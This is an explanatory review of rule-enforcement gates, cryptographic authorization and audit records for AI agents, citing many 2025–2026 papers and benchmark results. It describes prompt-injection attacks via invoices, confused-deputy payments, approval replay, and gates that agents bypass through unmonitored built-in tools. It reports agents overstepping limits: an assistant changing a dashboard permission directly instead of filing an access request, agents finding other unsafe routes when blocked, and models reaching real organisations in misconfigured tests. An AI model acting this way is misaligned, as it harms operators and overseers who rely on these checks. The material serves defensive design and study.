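# Neuro-symbolic rule enforcement and cryptographic approval of AI agent actions

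## How agents act, how they go wrong, and the tools used to constrain them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems, for example by sending a payment, editing a customer record or running code. The model picks these actions by predicting text, so its operator cannot know in advance exactly what it will do, and some actions, such as bank transfers, are hard to undo. Developers try to train models to behave well, while rule enforcement and cryptographic approval constrain actions from outside the model. Rule engines use logic to check each proposed action before it runs, and cryptographic gates let an action run only with a signed permission. Records and proofs then allow an outsider to check what the agent did and whether it met a policy, the set of rules its actions must satisfy.

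Most of these tools are decades old. Banks and operating systems had access rules, signatures and audit logs long before language models existed. Their use on agents is recent, and much of the literature consists of preprints and drafts. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on agents, which lists privilege escalation (a user or program gaining powers it should not have) and accountability gaps among the risks (CISA, 2026).

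### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is text containing its instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. It then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before choosing again. Each tool output therefore conditions the actions that follow, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, and one bad result can steer every later step.

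The model never touches the bank account. It emits text, and other software turns the text into a payment. That leaves a moment between proposal and execution when a gate, a component outside the model, can permit or refuse the call. (Security engineers know the strict form of such a component as a reference monitor.)

Suppose a finance agent may transfer at most 500 a day, and it proposes transfers of 200, 200 and 150 on the same day. A gate that checks each transfer separately allows all three, because each is below 500. To refuse the third, which would bring the day's total to 550, the gate needs a record that the agent has already sent 400. Such stored facts are the gate's state. The rule that the day's total never exceeds 500 is an invariant, a condition that must hold after every action.

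*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives a sample credential with the same two limits, allowing an agent up to 5,000 dollars per payment and 25,000 dollars a day. The design's rule evaluator checks only the values it is given and consults no external state, so another component has to supply the running total before the evaluator can enforce the daily limit.

### Seven failures

Sometimes an agent breaks a stated rule by mistake, without being attacked, as when the finance agent misreads an invoice and proposes a single transfer of 600. Hong and colleagues observed an airline agent in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against this was only in the model's instructions and no code enforced it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product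 developer Vivek Vuppala recalls a test in which an assistant was told that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was close. The assistant tried to change the permission directly instead of filing the required access request. The mistakes worth the effort of preventing are actions that take effect but not as intended. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which concerns mistaken agents and explicitly not malicious ones, calls these silent failures and distinguishes them from clean failures, where the action has no effect.

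Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the agent takes as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain a hidden line asking for payment to a different account, and a finance agent that reads it could then propose a transfer to the attacker. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a database engine can keep commands separate from stored data, but a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, so the prompt has no such boundary to defend. On this view, developers may never fully fix the problem and should put more of their effort into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do. Identity checks give little help. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng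 and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the employee has logged in properly and the operation is within the employee's permissions, but an injected instruction still determines what happens.

The transfers of 200, 200 and 150 are permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result. Steps can also combine harmfully when no amounts are involved. For example, reading a confidential file and sending an email are both routine, but doing one after the other can leak the file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, ranks enforcing safety over whole plans among the most pressing open problems, because the guarantees of today's runtime monitors cover single steps or short horizons.

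A confused deputy is a privileged program that acts for the wrong party. For example, an intern with no right to make payments asks the finance agent to settle a friend's invoice, and the agent uses its own payment rights to do so. The intern needs no hidden text, though injection is a common way to cause the same failure. Developers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and thinks that developers can only reduce the risk. David C recommends, among other things, cutting the agent's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing, an idea taken from an online exchange between two developers. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agencies' joint guidance includes a scenario of this type and warns that the audit log may look legitimate because the action ran under the agent's own trusted identity.

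An approval can also be used for a different action from the one intended. Suppose a manager approves a payment of 150 to one supplier. If the approval is just a "yes", the agent can use it to pay 150 to somebody else, or use it twice, which security engineers call replay. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) borrows the remedy from notaries, whose documents name the date, the parties and the transaction so that an earlier attestation cannot be used in place of the current one. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) also ask whether the action that runs is the one the gate approved. They relate this problem to an old class of software fault in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used.

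An agent's records can also be altered or missing. The finance director asks in the evening why 550 has left the account, but the log shows only two transfers of 200. Dembowski (2026), in *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the basic reason to distrust a log written by the agent's own process, which is that the software under audit also produces the evidence. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), also a working draft and not a standard, starts from the problem of an operator who silently alters or omits entries. *Right to History* (2026) argues more generally that academia and industry have built the policy layer for agents but left out the evidence layer. A bad record can also do harm the same day, because a gate that computes the day's spending from a log missing the second transfer will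 count only 200 as spent and allow the 150 transfer.

The remaining failure is a wrong or incomplete policy. A gate can enforce the finance agent's limit of 500 a day perfectly and still let it pay the wrong supplier, because the owner forgot to say which suppliers it may pay. Some policies are too vague for a program to check, such as a benchmark instruction quoted by Hong and colleagues to refuse anything "unsafe", a word the benchmark never defines. Even a clear policy can be mistranslated into logic. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures show that mistranslation is a risk, but they are not a good estimate of how often it would happen with company rules, because the benchmark tested planning problems and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their survey's nine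 main claims their lowest certainty rating.

### Neural guardrails and symbolic checks

A gate can use a neural guardrail or a symbolic check to decide whether to allow an action. A neural guardrail is a language model or classifier that judges whether the action is acceptable. It can apply rules that nobody has written precisely, but it can make mistakes. A symbolic check uses program code or formal logic, and it always gives the same answer for the same input. Hong and colleagues call the neural guardrail inductive because it generalises from examples, and the symbolic check deductive because it derives its verdict from a stated rule.

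A neural guardrail's error rate depends heavily on the model and the material. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, on ToxicChat, a dataset of chat messages. It caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of its alarms were false. The test did not cover actions such as bank transfers, and a newer classifier might do much better. Stronger models do break fewer rules. Hong and colleagues found that changing from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-Bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. They object, however, to the type of assurance a low error rate provides. A company that could lose its patient database in one incident wants to know whether an action can be ruled out, even with an attacker present, and a low error rate does not establish that.

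Hong and colleagues list six kinds of symbolic checks. Code can validate the arguments of a call, for instance that the amount and the payee are allowed. It can reject output that does not fit the tool's format. It can enforce an order, so that no other tool runs until the user has logged in. It can track where information flows and keep one customer's data away from an agent serving another. It can prompt the user for confirmation instead of relying on the model to do so, and it can show a prewritten summary instead of one the model writes.

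A repeatable answer can still be wrong, and some rules cannot be checked this way at all. Code cannot reliably detect whether an assistant has kept a neutral tone or invented a fact, or easily determine whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Hong and colleagues leave such rules to neural guardrails. Designs also differ in what happens when a check cannot decide. Uchibeke's design fails closed, refusing the action whenever the check cannot be completed. *Look Before You Leap* allows a verifier to abstain. In its example, a check on command-line options would wrongly reject a valid command if forced to rule, so it abstains and the command goes through. That may be acceptable in a developer's tool, but for the finance agent, an abstention that lets a transfer out amounts to having no gate on that transfer.

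Neuro-symbolic research combines learning systems with rule-governed ones in many ways. Some systems, for example, treat a neural network's predictions as soft evidence inside a logical model. For agents, the term has a narrower meaning, in which a neural model proposes actions and a symbolic component decides whether to execute them. In the system built by Weng and colleagues, a neural planner drafts steps but has no authority to execute them, and a deterministic controller dispatches only calls that match a signed instruction. They aim to ensure that even a corrupted planner cannot dispatch anything outside the authorization, but they do not try to prevent an attacker from corrupting it. They also count cryptography as a form of symbolic computation, which is reasonable because a signature check has only two results, valid or invalid.

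Training shifts how a model tends to behave but does not guarantee any single output. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's code runs, limits the damage from bad code or stray network traffic. As Uchibeke observes, it does not enforce a spending limit, because a well-formed payment request to an allowed service can still leave the sandbox. Uchibeke, whose company develops a pre-action gate, presents such gates, sandboxes and neural guardrail screening as complementary.

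### Four cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. If a file still matches the digest that an auditor stored last week, nobody has changed the file since. The digest does not show who wrote the file or whether its contents are true, and anyone who edits an unprotected file can compute a new digest for it.

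A signer produces a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature establishes that someone with the private key signed exactly the bytes being checked. It does not establish that the signed statement is true, that the signer had the authority to make it, or that the key is still held only by its rightful owner.

A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the receiver. If the tag is correct, the receiver knows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody altered it on the way. The tag cannot prove to an outsider who sent the message, because the receiver has the same key and could have made the tag.

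A zero-knowledge proof, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define it, lets a prover show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The finance agent's operator could use one to show that the day's listed transfers total no more than 500 without disclosing the amounts or payees. The proof would not establish that the hidden list is complete, or that the bank carried out those transfers and no others.

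If two programs write the same transfer with its fields in a different order, the digests will differ. Designs therefore fix one canonical encoding, a single permitted way to write each request. Dembowski's design sorts the field names and removes unnecessary spaces.

People can easily read more into a valid signature than it proves. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish several kinds of evidence that people tend to confuse. A login shows which agent is calling, and a delegation shows that the employer lets this agent pay bills. Neither shows that this transfer of 150 satisfies today's policy, and evidence that it does would still not show what the bank did next. Each kind of evidence also depends on a trusted base of hardware, code and keys that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Uchibeke lists what one gate depends on: the surrounding software must call the gate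 before each tool runs, the rule engine must be deterministic, and the signing keys must stay secret. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) addresses the same weakness in records of agents' actions. A signed record comes from the same machine whose integrity may be in doubt, so the paper proposes a separate statement about the machine's state, rooted in its hardware.

### An unsettled vocabulary

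Researchers use different names for similar designs, including guardrails, shields, runtime enforcement and Uchibeke's "pre-action authorization". *Look Before You Leap* uses "pre-action verification" for a deterministic check at the same point. "Guardrail" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it covers both probabilistic classifiers and deterministic rules. Dantas and colleagues offer a more useful division by task. Specification states the rule formally, verification determines whether a plan satisfies it, and enforcement intervenes when the plan does not.

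The term "proof of behaviour" is used even less consistently. It generally means evidence that an outsider can check about what an agent did or whether it met a policy, but projects use "proof" for quite different things. Dembowski's protocol combines a policy gate with receipts, which are signed records of single actions that each contain the hash of the previous receipt. The draft claims that the absence of a denial in the record proves that nobody consulted the policy, but a gate that allowed the action would leave no denial either.

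Jin and colleagues use a protected area of a processor to sign a statement that a named guardrail ran before the agent's response. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety. By their own figures, a valid attestation could cover a classifier that missed 46% of the unsafe messages. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), the title refers to a sealed record of an action that another party can replay, provided that the interpreter is deterministic and the record declares everything the action depended on. *Anumati* (2026) distinguishes "proof of acceptance", a timestamped record that somebody agreed to a document, from "proof of adherence", a record for each action that cites the policy clause, the agent's reasoning and the decision. The recorded reasoning is text the model wrote before acting, so it is weaker evidence of compliance than the term "proof of adherence" suggests.

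## Where the gate sits and what it must control

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. It worried most about a legitimate user who writes programs to reach data above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. An AI agent resembles the user the panel worried about, because it has legitimate access and its operator cannot predict what it will attempt.

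Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Security engineers now call the second requirement complete mediation. Any program that runs while the monitor is suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and small too. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely.

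*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that untrusted text in an agent's prompt can override a rule written in the same prompt. Having a second model check compliance helps only partly, because that model still reads text the agent controls.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the finance agent, which can send up to 500 a day, has already sent 200 today and proposes to send another 200 to a supplier. The gate first intercepts the call and suspends it before it reaches the bank.

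The gate then normalises the arguments, so that "200" and "200.00" reach the rule as the same number. The bank must receive the normalised version, not the agent's original text, or the gate could check one payment and release another. If a field is missing, there may be nothing to check. In a public test of Uchibeke's gate, 173 of the 2,419 refusals were for incomplete or malformed calls.

The next step is the policy lookup. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor builds a description of the action's type, arguments and surrounding messages. It passes this description to a rule engine, along with the user's authenticated identity and a record of what has happened in the system so far.

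The gate decides by working out the state that the action would produce. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Here the projected total is 400, which is within the limit, so the gate allows the transfer and stores 400 as the new total. If the agent then proposes a transfer of 150, the projected total is 550, which is over the limit. The gate refuses, discards the projection and returns a reason to the agent, which can try something else. A gate that handles several calls at once also has to reserve each amount while it decides. Otherwise, it could check two transfers against the same old total and allow both, even if their sum takes the total over the limit.

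The gate releases the credential (the key or password that the bank requires) only after the decision. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* can insert it into the web request on the server before the request goes to the bank, so the agent never receives it.

A crash at this moment leaves the gate with no record of whether the bank has paid. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this problem in a gate for changes to cloud infrastructure. The gate sends an identifying number with each request and can later use it to look up the request's outcome. In 25 simulated crashes during or just after the request, the gate recovered the correct outcome every time without repeating a change. Where a service offers no such lookup, the gate treats the permission as used and the agent has to apply again.

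### Four places for the gate

Developers can put the gate at one or more points between the agent and the bank. The table compares four of these points.

| Placement | What it covers | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent's process | Tool calls that the agent's framework passes to the hook | The framework and everything else in that process |
| Gateway or proxy | Calls that travel through it, from any number of agents | The gateway's machine, and the settings that close other routes |
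| Policy engine in each service | Every request to that service, whoever sends it | Each service's enforcement and its configuration |
| Hardware-held key | Every action that the receiving service refuses without the key's authorization | The hardware, the code that may use the key, and the service's own check |

A hook is a function that the agent's framework, the software running the loop, calls before each tool runs. It is easy to install and has direct access to the details of the tool call, but it works only if the framework stops when told to. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used open-source frameworks. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped one branch of the agent's work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead, so a rejection could come too late to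 prevent it. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault did not appear on ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about 1 millisecond to each change. These results depend on every action passing through the gate. The work partly meets Anderson's third demand. Khan used software to verify a model of the gate's core, then compared the model with the running code over 12 million operations and found no difference. Khan presents the comparison as evidence, not proof, that the code matches the model.

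A gateway runs as a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, and passes on or refuses calls from the agents behind it. Taking over an agent's process does not by itself give an attacker control of the gateway's rules. The owner can also keep one policy for many agents. However, somebody has to make sure the agents' calls go through the gateway.

A policy engine inside the service avoids that routing problem. He and Yu use one in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The engine rejects any protected change that lacks their gate's mark, whichever program sends it. On Amazon's cloud, they use the built-in permission system, which can limit which actions a caller takes on which resources but cannot always limit a particular argument, such as the network port to open. They send requests that need such limits through a proxy that reads the arguments. A rule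 inside one service also covers only that service's requests. If the finance agent pays from accounts at two banks, neither bank can enforce a combined limit of 500 without information from the other.

The fourth placement keeps a key in hardware that does not export it, such as a security chip or a protected area of a processor. The bank carries out a transfer only with an authorization made with that key. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, uses two checks. A protected environment checks the proposed action and issues an authorization for that action alone. The component that carries out the action, such as a payment interface, verifies the authorization and uses it up immediately before acting. A stolen authorization is useless without a second key that proves the holder's identity.

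This design is largely untested as hardware. Das's sample code passes all 58 of its own tests and takes a median of 0.39 milliseconds per action, but it is ordinary Python software that keeps its keys in normal memory. Das warns against treating these figures as the speed of a secure chip. Das also has patent applications pending on parts of the design, which could affect who adopts it.

### Why the agent should not hold the credentials

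An agent that has the bank password can bypass the gate by calling the bank directly, and so can the software wrapped around the agent if it has the password. He and Yu therefore require that neither the agent nor its wrapper has any standing credential that can change the live system.

The alternative is a credential broker, a component that keeps the real credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf after a successful check. Brokers commonly either insert a permanent key into each approved request or obtain a temporary credential limited to the approved action. He and Yu take the second approach. Their Kubernetes credentials expire after 60 seconds, but Amazon's service sets a minimum of 15 minutes, so a leaked Amazon credential could remain usable within its restrictions for up to that long.

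The whole process added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an Amazon one. Cryptography took very little of this time. On Amazon, checking whether the system had changed since the approval took 85 milliseconds. Obtaining an Amazon credential took 47 milliseconds according to the paper's tables but 105 according to its text, and only the lower figure fits the total. Either delay would be acceptable for a firewall change or a supplier payment.

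The broker let no unauthorized change through in nine kinds of simulated attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each. This result mainly confirms that the checks work as designed, because He and Yu belong to the project that develops the broker and chose the cases themselves. It also depends on the cloud services rejecting everyone except the broker and the holders of its credentials.

A broker concentrates the risk, because whoever controls it can use every credential it holds. It also does not make up for an incomplete policy, since it attaches the bank key to any payment the rules allow.

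### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport, the gate that Uchibeke's company develops, is a hook that must return a result before the framework runs a tool. The "passport" is a signed file listing what the agent may do and within what limits. The rules are declarative, so their author lists conditions for refusal, such as an amount above the agent's maximum, instead of writing a program. Uchibeke has published 21 sets of these rules, for areas including payments, file access and messaging.

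The gate checks that the passport is active and lists the requested capability, and that a rule set exists for that capability. It then checks whether the agent's owner has completed enough identity verification for this type of action, and applies the rules one by one. The specification also allows a third outcome, referring the action to a person, but the sample implementation does not yet include it.

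Across 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99% took less than 77. These times cover processing on the company's servers and exclude network time from the agent. Looking up the passport took about 20 milliseconds, applying the rules 15 and signing the decision 10. Running the check locally was slower, at a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process.

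Uchibeke's company also ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. The gate had little effect on this result, since it allowed 581 of the 586 transfers that reached it. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy in one passage as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0, and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients. If the first description is right, the gate would have refused honest transfers too. The contest does show that persuading the model was not enough to get past the gate, but it doesn't show how a policy that lets the agent do useful work would have held up. Anderson warned that when a hired team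 fails to break into a system, the only conclusion is that the system's security is unknown.

### aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the decision in a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Its main addition is that it verifies the identity of the person asking. Each user message carries a message authentication code computed with that user's secret key. The code covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use number. By default, the gateway rejects messages more than 300 seconds old. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of that message's sender.

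The gateway then checks whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are allowed, and whether there have been too many calls. If an intern asks a finance agent to settle a friend's invoice, the gateway applies the intern's permissions instead of the agent's and refuses. But if the finance director asks the agent to process an invoice containing a hidden instruction, the resulting call carries the director's permissions, as Kodathala acknowledges. Only the limits on arguments and call rates can then stop the payment.

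Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times. The 14 models that completed the test never attempted the dangerous call in 38% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through. Kodathala concedes that this follows directly from a policy that bars the user from those tools.

A comparison on nine incident types gives better evidence about identity. The full design blocked all nine, while a version without user identity, modelled on the Open Agent Passport, blocked four. In the other five, somebody posed as the owner to use a tool that the owner legitimately needs. Kodathala rebuilt the Open Agent Passport's policy logic and did not run its code, so the test supports adding identity but does not rank the two products.

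For the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Kodathala allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and success on tasks without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. Both models had an attack success rate of zero even without the gateway, so in this small test, with 20 pairs of task and attack per condition, the gateway reduced usefulness with no measured gain in safety.

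Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision and compares this with the Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds. The comparison is unfair because the lower figure is for a local policy check, while the higher one includes a passport lookup, signing and web-request handling on a remote server.

### Actions that do not pass through the gate

Kodathala states that a fully compromised agent runtime with its own tools can act without consulting the gateway. This also happened without an attack in tests with two runtimes whose built-in tools were still switched on. The model used those tools, and the gateway received no call. By default, the gateway also only returns a verdict, so enforcement depends on the runtime following it.

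Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can scan the runtime's settings for overlapping tools. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The operator can also use the credential broker, which leaves a tool that avoids the gateway with no secret to use. All three depend on the operator setting them up correctly.

This gap is common to all such designs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) assumes, among other things, that a deployment excludes other routes, protects the checking component and keeps exclusive control of the credentials. Das requires operators to consider every route to the same result, including direct calls to a service, browser control and other plug-ins, and admits that a software library cannot prove that operators have closed them all. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had reached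 three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

*Kairos* (2026) tries to cover more by moving the monitor down to the point where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. A monitor at the tool-call level receives only the actions the agent declares, while one at the boundary receives everything that crosses it, provided the isolation leaves no other channel. This data is difficult to interpret because the monitor often has to approximate where a piece of it came from, and nobody can specify the user's intent completely in advance. If the monitor can only allow or refuse, it will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through.

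### What failing closed costs

A gate that fails closed blocks actions when it malfunctions. In He and Yu's system, an outage of the broker blocks every change by every agent. The broker also needs current information about withdrawn permissions and keeps its copy for only five seconds, so it soon refuses everything if it loses contact with the source. He and Yu run three copies of the broker to make an outage less likely, but they cannot remove its dependence on Amazon, whose credential service began rejecting requests once the broker sent more than about 240 a second.

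Strict checks refuse some requests even when nothing has broken. He and Yu's broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload when it allowed no changes between approval and execution. Those changes included edits to descriptions and labels, which would rarely make an action dangerous.

For the finance agent, a refused payment usually means a late one, which is better than an unauthorized one. For an agent that shuts down a failing machine, doing nothing could be more harmful than acting without approval, so operators need another way to act. He and Yu provide an emergency route for people, with separate credentials that agents cannot use. Uchibeke lets operators switch to allowing actions when the gate is unavailable. This setting is intended for development and migration, and the log records the switch. Das's draft forbids allowing protected actions when the gate is unavailable and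 never treats a timeout as approval.

*Kairos* adds the option of holding an action and releasing it later. The agent can carry on in the meantime, so the monitor must notify it if the action is refused. Otherwise, the agent will continue as if the action had gone through. Somebody must also decide whether to release the action. Khan's gate guarantees that a held action does not run before a decision, but not that a decision will ever come, so a payment to a supplier can miss its due date even when the gate works as specified.

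## Turning a written policy into rules a program can check

A gate can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate, but companies mostly write their policies in English. For example, the retail policy in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, requires a refund to go to either the original payment method or an existing gift card. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned that sentence into a precondition, a condition that must hold before a particular tool may run.

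### From a sentence to a precondition

The tool here processes returns of items in an order, and the agent calls it with an order number and a payment method for the refund. The precondition permits the call if the proposed method matches the one on record for that order or has an identifier containing the text "gift_card". The gate has to look up the recorded method in the shop's database, since it may not appear in the conversation. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it, even though its instructions contained the rule. With the precondition in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

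The precondition is looser than the English rule, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation. The rule requires a gift card that already exists in the customer's account, while the precondition only checks for a piece of text. A full translation would also need the list of cards on the account. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that has this information. In the paper's example, the gate stops an exchange partly because the gift card is not on the customer's account.

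Airline rules work the same way. τ²-Bench has a rule against cancelling a trip that the passenger has partly flown. To enforce it as a precondition on the cancellation tool, a program needs the reservation's list of flights and the status of each one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline's policy document states twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules.

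A check's reliability also depends on who supplies the data. To confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer, Hong and colleagues added a user ID to the cancellation tool's arguments and compared it with the ticket's owner. The agent fills in that ID, so the comparison alone can't confirm that it belongs to the person in the chat. Sankar and colleagues treat everything in the call as untrusted and take the facts from the company's own database. A note in a tool result claiming that the customer has approved an exchange therefore doesn't count as approval.

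### Six kinds of check

The six kinds of check that Hong and colleagues list differ mainly in the information the gate needs. API validation compares the arguments of a call with stored data, as the refund precondition does. A schema constraint checks only the form of a call, so it would stop a cancellation without a ticket number but not the cancellation of somebody else's ticket.

Temporal logic, which enforces an order of steps, needs a history of earlier calls. Information-flow control needs a record of where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

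User confirmation and response templates (the prewritten summaries) take over tasks that the model could get wrong. Without them, the model might claim that a customer had agreed to a cancellation when the customer had not, or misdescribe the cancellation afterwards.

### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues first checked whether agent benchmarks state any rules. They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 85% gave the agent either no safety requirements (49 benchmarks) or only broad goals with undefined terms (19). Only seven stated requirements that somebody could verify from the agent's actions, and the other five were unclear.

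Without stated rules, the expected behaviour can be inconsistent. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for customer-management agents, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, while another requires an answer to nearly the same question, so no single rule could satisfy both. But the 85% figure describes what researchers choose to test, and a bank or airline is likely to have far more explicit policies than a benchmark.

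The five benchmarks with rules for the whole agent, rather than for single tasks, all test agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. Their designers could list the tools and work out what each must not do. This is much harder for an agent that can control a whole computer, so the later results of Hong and colleagues provide little evidence about such agents.

For their second study, they went through three policies sentence by sentence. Two came with the benchmarks τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. The third was written for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records and came without a policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of its requirements, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38.

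Some sentences only gave information or described things the agent could not affect. Excluding these left 126 requirements, and the six kinds of check could enforce 93 of them (74%). API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates were enough for 88 of those 93 (95%). API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-Bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench.

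A language model wrote the medical policy, which may not resemble what a hospital would impose. This did not inflate the main result, because code could enforce only 34 of the policy's 57 requirements, compared with 59 of 69 in the other two policies. Even the count of 34 is generous, since it includes ten checks that Hong and colleagues did not implement because they lacked the medical knowledge, such as which dosage units suit which drug. A hospital could supply those facts, but its staff would have to write them down.

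The five requirements that needed temporal logic or information-flow control all came from the medical policy. Counting requirements may understate how much the harder checks matter, because agents can break one rule many times. On τ²-Bench, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built stopped 1,702 calls, of which 411 came too early, mostly before the agent had identified the customer or looked up the record.

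### Rule-breaking and task success

The third study ran agents with and without the checks, and every agent had the full policy in its instructions. The table gives the share of runs without the checks that broke at least one enforceable rule, and the share of tasks completed at the first attempt. The p-value is the probability of a difference in task success at least as large as the one observed if the checks had no effect.

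| Benchmark and model | Runs | Broke a rule without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
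| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, generic web requests | 300 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |
| MedAgentBench with a manipulative user, specific tools | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured | – |
| MedAgentBench with a manipulative user, generic web requests | 50 | 78% | not measured | not measured | – |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This result was guaranteed because the same code blocks violations and counts them. If a check encoded the policy incorrectly and allowed a forbidden action, it would also fail to count the violation. CAR-bench's own policy score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. That score is a more independent measure, although a language model produces part of it.

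The figures for task success are more informative because the design did not guarantee them. Success rose in all five comparisons, but only two of the gains are statistically significant. The tests were small, partly because one run of a benchmark cost about 80 dollars, so they could miss a modest gain or loss. Still, the results are evidence against the common worry that such checks make an agent much less useful.

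Hong and colleagues suggest that agents improved because refusals came with explanations, so they could try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of explanations separately, using five smaller open models on τ²-Bench. Task success averaged 72.7% without a gate and 68.9% with a gate that only reported that the call had not run. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without a gate.

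They also had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the English policy, including the parts that nobody had formalised. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without a gate and 6.5% with the gate and its hints. Some of the 6.5% may be the judge's mistakes, but the figure is a useful check on the zero violations reported when a gate is scored against its own rules.

Other evidence is much less favourable. Dantas and colleagues report a τ-bench study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the verifier tax, but bases the finding on that study alone. The safest conclusion is that the effect of blocking on task completion varies a lot with the model, the rules and what the agent learns from a refusal.

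### Requirements that resist formalisation

None of the six checks could enforce the other 33 requirements, which Hong and colleagues sort into four themes. Some concern style, such as keeping a neutral tone. Code can ban particular words, but an answer can be biased without using any of them.

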